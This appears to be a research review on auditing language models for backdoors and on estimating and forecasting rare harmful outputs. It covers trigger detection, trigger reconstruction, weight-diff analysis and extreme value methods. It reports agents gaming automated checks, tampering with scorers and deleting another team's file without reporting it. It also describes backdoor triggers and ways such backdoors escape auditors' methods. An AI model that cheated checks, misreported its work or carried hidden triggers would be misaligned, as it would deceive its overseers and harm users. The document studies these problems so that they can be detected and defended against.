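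| Triggered examples in the SAE's data | Language | Best F1 | Largest fall in switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | French | 0.95 | 38 points |
| 1% | French | 1.00 | 79 points |
| 0.02% | German | 0.95 | 2 points |
| 1% | German | 1.00 | 92 points |
| None | French | 0.82 | none reported |
| None | German | 0.91 | none reported |

More examples of the trigger gave better detectors and much better control. At layer 26, the best F1 for French rose from 0.30 to 0.87. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an SAE can lack a feature because the concept is rare in its training data. Even 0.02% is high, about 125 times the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

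An auditor won't know the trigger, so the SAEs trained on data without triggers are the most useful case. Adding one of their features made the model write French after 91% of untriggered prompts, and adding another made it write German after 93%. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked, so the reconstructions had lost most of the triggers' signal.

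We would expect this if the behaviour belongs to the core and the trigger to the tail, but a generally poor reconstruction could have the same effect. The split was also less clean at layer 26. The SAEs without triggers had very weak detectors there, yet removing their features still cut triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%.

Some features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on whether the model switched to French. One, in the output of an attention layer (the part of a model that moves information between tokens), had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it changed nothing. At the end of the network, the best features mostly reflected that the model was already going to write French, and removing them did not reduce the switching either. The features that controlled the switch were in the activations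 that pass from layer to layer. An auditor who finds a perfect detector can therefore use it to flag suspicious prompts, but may not be able to use it to turn off the backdoor.

Antoun and colleagues report the best of many SAEs with different settings, so these results don't show how reliably the features would reappear with another seed.

The model produces this behaviour at least partly with components it also uses for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the attention heads that respond to the triggers also process normal French and German. Something similar may happen when a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding the trigger makes the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. The model would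 then answer the request through the same mechanism it uses for harmless ones.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, however, reports that the activation vectors behind a backdoor consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. A detector built from ordinary jailbreaks might therefore miss a backdoor that produces the same behaviour.

An auditor who has the original model can also train an SAE on the difference between its activations and those of the suspect model. This removes much of what the two models share, so a rare feature has less to compete with. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. The best feature fired only on triggered prompts and scored 0.40 on Kumar's scale. This was the highest possible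 score, because 20% of the test prompts contained the trigger and a feature counts as active on only 5% of the test prompts. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, scored about 0.01. The study was small and its trigger was common, so it shows the advantage of subtracting the original model but does not show that the method would work for a rare trigger.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

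Memorisation lets a model learn a trigger from a few documents, but it can also expose the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits this memorisation. A backdoored model often recites parts of its poisoned training data, including the trigger, when given only the markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings and tests what each one does inside the model. A real trigger tends to attract the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable.

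The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. When the behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

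Backdoors also often respond to only part of the trigger, which makes the search easier. In some of Microsoft's models, a single token was enough. But in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, triggers that looked similar to the real one mostly failed to set off the behaviour.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test the case where an auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour never recovered a trigger, and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings and ranking them by how often they produced the behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

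However, the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an auditor could test every single token, but not all of the million billion three-token sequences. The auditor would have no realistic chance of finding a three-token trigger unless the model responded partially to one of its tokens, which would make the search much easier. Hughes and colleagues also found that many poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a useful warning even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

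Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning data in a backdoored model of their own, so the Microsoft scanner might miss the backdoor. Their alternative is to train a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

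One of their backdoors responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above normal. An auditor probably wouldn't have such prompts, but prompts that nearly matched the trigger averaged 3.7 standard deviations above normal, so a large collection of ordinary prompts could lead the auditor to the right subject. For another backdoor, which responded to racist prompts, near matches averaged only about 0.5. The researchers had also added a few groups of related prompts to the test collection by hand, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain them.

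All these searches depend in some way on what the model does with particular inputs. An auditor who has the original model can avoid this by comparing its weights with the suspect model's, because fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not the trigger appears again. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the original weights from the suspect model's, find the main directions of the difference and translate them into the words they promote. In 11 of 12 tests on a model with four billion parameters, their best version put a word that names the hidden behaviour among its top ten words. Methods that compared the models' activations or outputs on ordinary text did as well on some backdoors, but failed when the suspect model behaved like the original on such text. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight comparison, and no method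 withstood both kinds of concealment.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the trigger, and often ranked it first or second. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The weights show which words the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so an auditor would still have to test each candidate in a prompt to see whether it triggers a backdoor.

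## Harmful outputs that are rare or common in use

Misbehaviour caused by a backdoor can be rare because the trigger is rare. A model can also occasionally misbehave on an ordinary prompt. It usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so an answer it almost never gives still has some chance of appearing.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. They first had each model choose the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

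| Model | Likeliest token at every step | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare mistakes could matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

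For a given request, the model's activations just before its reply are the same in all 10,000 samples. Any feature active at that point is equally active before the refusals and before the one harmful answer, and the replies diverge only when sampling produces different tokens. So the harmful answer can be very rare even if every feature that influences whether the model refuses is common.

### One in a million, ten million times

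Suppose a model behaves harmfully with probability one in a million per query, and users send ten million queries. The expected number of harmful outputs is 10, and the actual number will usually be between 4 and 17. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995.$$

If a model produces a harmful output once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million queries in a row without a harmful output.

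A rate of one in a million is an average across queries, and some queries are more likely than others to produce the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Very different spreads of elicitation probability can have the same average. The three below each lead to about 10 harmful outputs in ten million queries. The last column gives the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in a test that samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 random queries.

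| Elicitation probabilities | Chance that the test reveals the behaviour |
|---|---|
| One in a million for every query | 63% |
| One in 1,000 for one query in 1,000, otherwise zero | 47% |
| Certain for one query in a million, otherwise zero | 0.1% |

The last row resembles a backdoor with a rare trigger. In the first row, the queries are all common, and an auditor looking for an unusual feature that fires only before the harmful outputs would find none.

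### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment, using only a small test. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the likely shape of the distribution's upper end. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in one common case its logarithm approaches a straight line at high scores:

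$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with a negative slope $a$. The worst of $n$ queries should score near the level that a share $1/n$ of queries exceed. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and solving gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad -\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

The second equation is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor, which is less than 1. The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

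Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\log p_n$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Queries | $-\log p_n$ | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
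| 10,000,000 | 1.8 | 16% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no harmful output, yet the forecast is that ten million queries would include one that draws a harmful output about one time in six. This extrapolates further than Jones and colleagues did, since their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of their tests.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

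The main experiments concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the instructions out. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

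The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. But most of these errors were in tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The measure was also narrow. In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

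Jones and colleagues also tested the method on behaviour that no user asks for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions about its role. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. They caution that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

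The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. This assumption can fail when an attacker changes tactics or a new product attracts new kinds of query. The problem is worse for a rare trigger. If none of the test queries contains it, the ten highest scores reflect some other weakness, and so does the fitted line.

### Measuring a rare output directly

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each test query, and estimating one for a full answer can take thousands of samples. Other research estimates small probabilities with far fewer samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often a particular token will be a model's top choice for the next one, given random inputs of a certain kind, such as strings of Spanish tokens. The models were transformers with one,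 two and four layers. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which the researchers measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then weights each input to correct for this:

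$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{output}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output}\}\right].$$

If the true probability is one in a million and $q$ raises it to one in ten, 1,000 samples from $q$ contain about 100 hits. If every hit is 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, each counts as 0.00001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

The other approach used the model's activations and did not need to find an input that produced the token. Its best version split each sampled activation into two parts, then combined parts from different activations as if the two parts were independent. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the token.

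Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for using activations, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They hope that activation-based methods could eventually help detect a model that behaves well only during training.

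Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and tokens and found the comparison less clear. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have, to adjust all estimates before scoring them. The older activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

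Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them and raises the threshold. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older activation method did best because it tends to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's score, for example, a tenfold underestimate gets a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

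Newer work estimates the probability of whole answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues steer a model away from refusing, sample answers from the steered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

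Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the model's weights to make the event more common. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the event to start. In one group of tests, on events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But the models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check. Such checks are much harder for something like a plan to deceive.

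### Does a smooth curve mean one mechanism?

If the risk changes smoothly between common failures and rare ones, the same mechanism may produce them all at different strengths, and the rare ones would need no separate component. Suppose a single internal signal determines whether a model complies with a harmful request, and each unit multiplies the odds of complying by $e$. Raising the signal by 7 units would multiply the odds by about 1,100. This would raise a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer to about 10%, and a one-in-a-million chance to about 0.1%.

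Angell and colleagues' method gives this idea some support. They steered each model along its refusal direction, a signal that models use on many subjects, and the rare answers became common enough to count. The method's efficiency is more informative than its agreement with ordinary sampling. If steering had mainly produced answers that the original model hardly ever gives, most of the weights would have been tiny and the estimates poor. Agreement alone is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because importance sampling gives the right answer on average for any $q$ that covers all the harmful outputs.

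The smooth curve itself is much weaker evidence. As Jones and colleagues explain, the maxima of many different distributions converge to one of just three forms. Their straight line could therefore appear whether one mechanism or fifty lay behind the scores. For example, suppose one weakness makes a share $c_1 e^{a\psi}$ of queries score above $\psi$, and an unrelated weakness does the same for a share $c_2 e^{a\psi}$ of other queries. The total is

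$$S(\psi) = (c_1 + c_2)\,e^{a\psi},$$

whose logarithm is still a perfectly straight line. If the second weakness had a shallower slope and affected few queries, it could be invisible in the test but cause most of the harm in deployment.

Some of the smoothness also comes from a language model's last step, which converts scores for all possible tokens into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Small changes in the scores therefore change the probabilities gradually, whatever mechanism lies behind them. Yang and colleagues stress that many different sequences of tokens can lead to the same harmful event, and that a search may find only the easiest ones.

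A better test, which none of these studies ran, would suppress one candidate component, such as a persona feature, and measure the elicitation probabilities again. If one mechanism were responsible, the probabilities should fall both for queries that rarely elicit harmful outputs and for those that often do. If they changed only for the queries that often elicit harmful outputs, the rare failures would probably have another cause.

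### Failures that are common

The same model can fail rarely in one setting and usually in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran experiments on 20,111 agents, built from six leading models, that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 44% of those with one. In another experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. Seeing the cheat did not change the agents' weights, so those weights must already have made cheating possible. A feature behind the cheating could therefore be rarely active when agents are tested alone but active in most runs once they share their work.

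Some agents cheat often without any such example. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

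Even the lowest of these rates is 8,000 times one in a million. If runs are independent, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

| Rate per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 62.8% | 5 |
| 0.8% | about 570 |
| One in a million | about 4.6 million |

A developer can find failures this frequent without using extreme value theory or looking inside the model.

Measured rates of cheating depend on how researchers detect it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its figures for cheating in cybersecurity tests as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as what its detection tool found, not as absolute claims about any model. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's tests doesn't mean that users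 will see cheating in 0.8% of runs.

An SAE trained on general web text may still lack a feature for such cheating, because that text contains few records of agents at work. But when cheating is frequent, researchers have plenty of examples they can use to train a linear probe or add to the SAE's training data.
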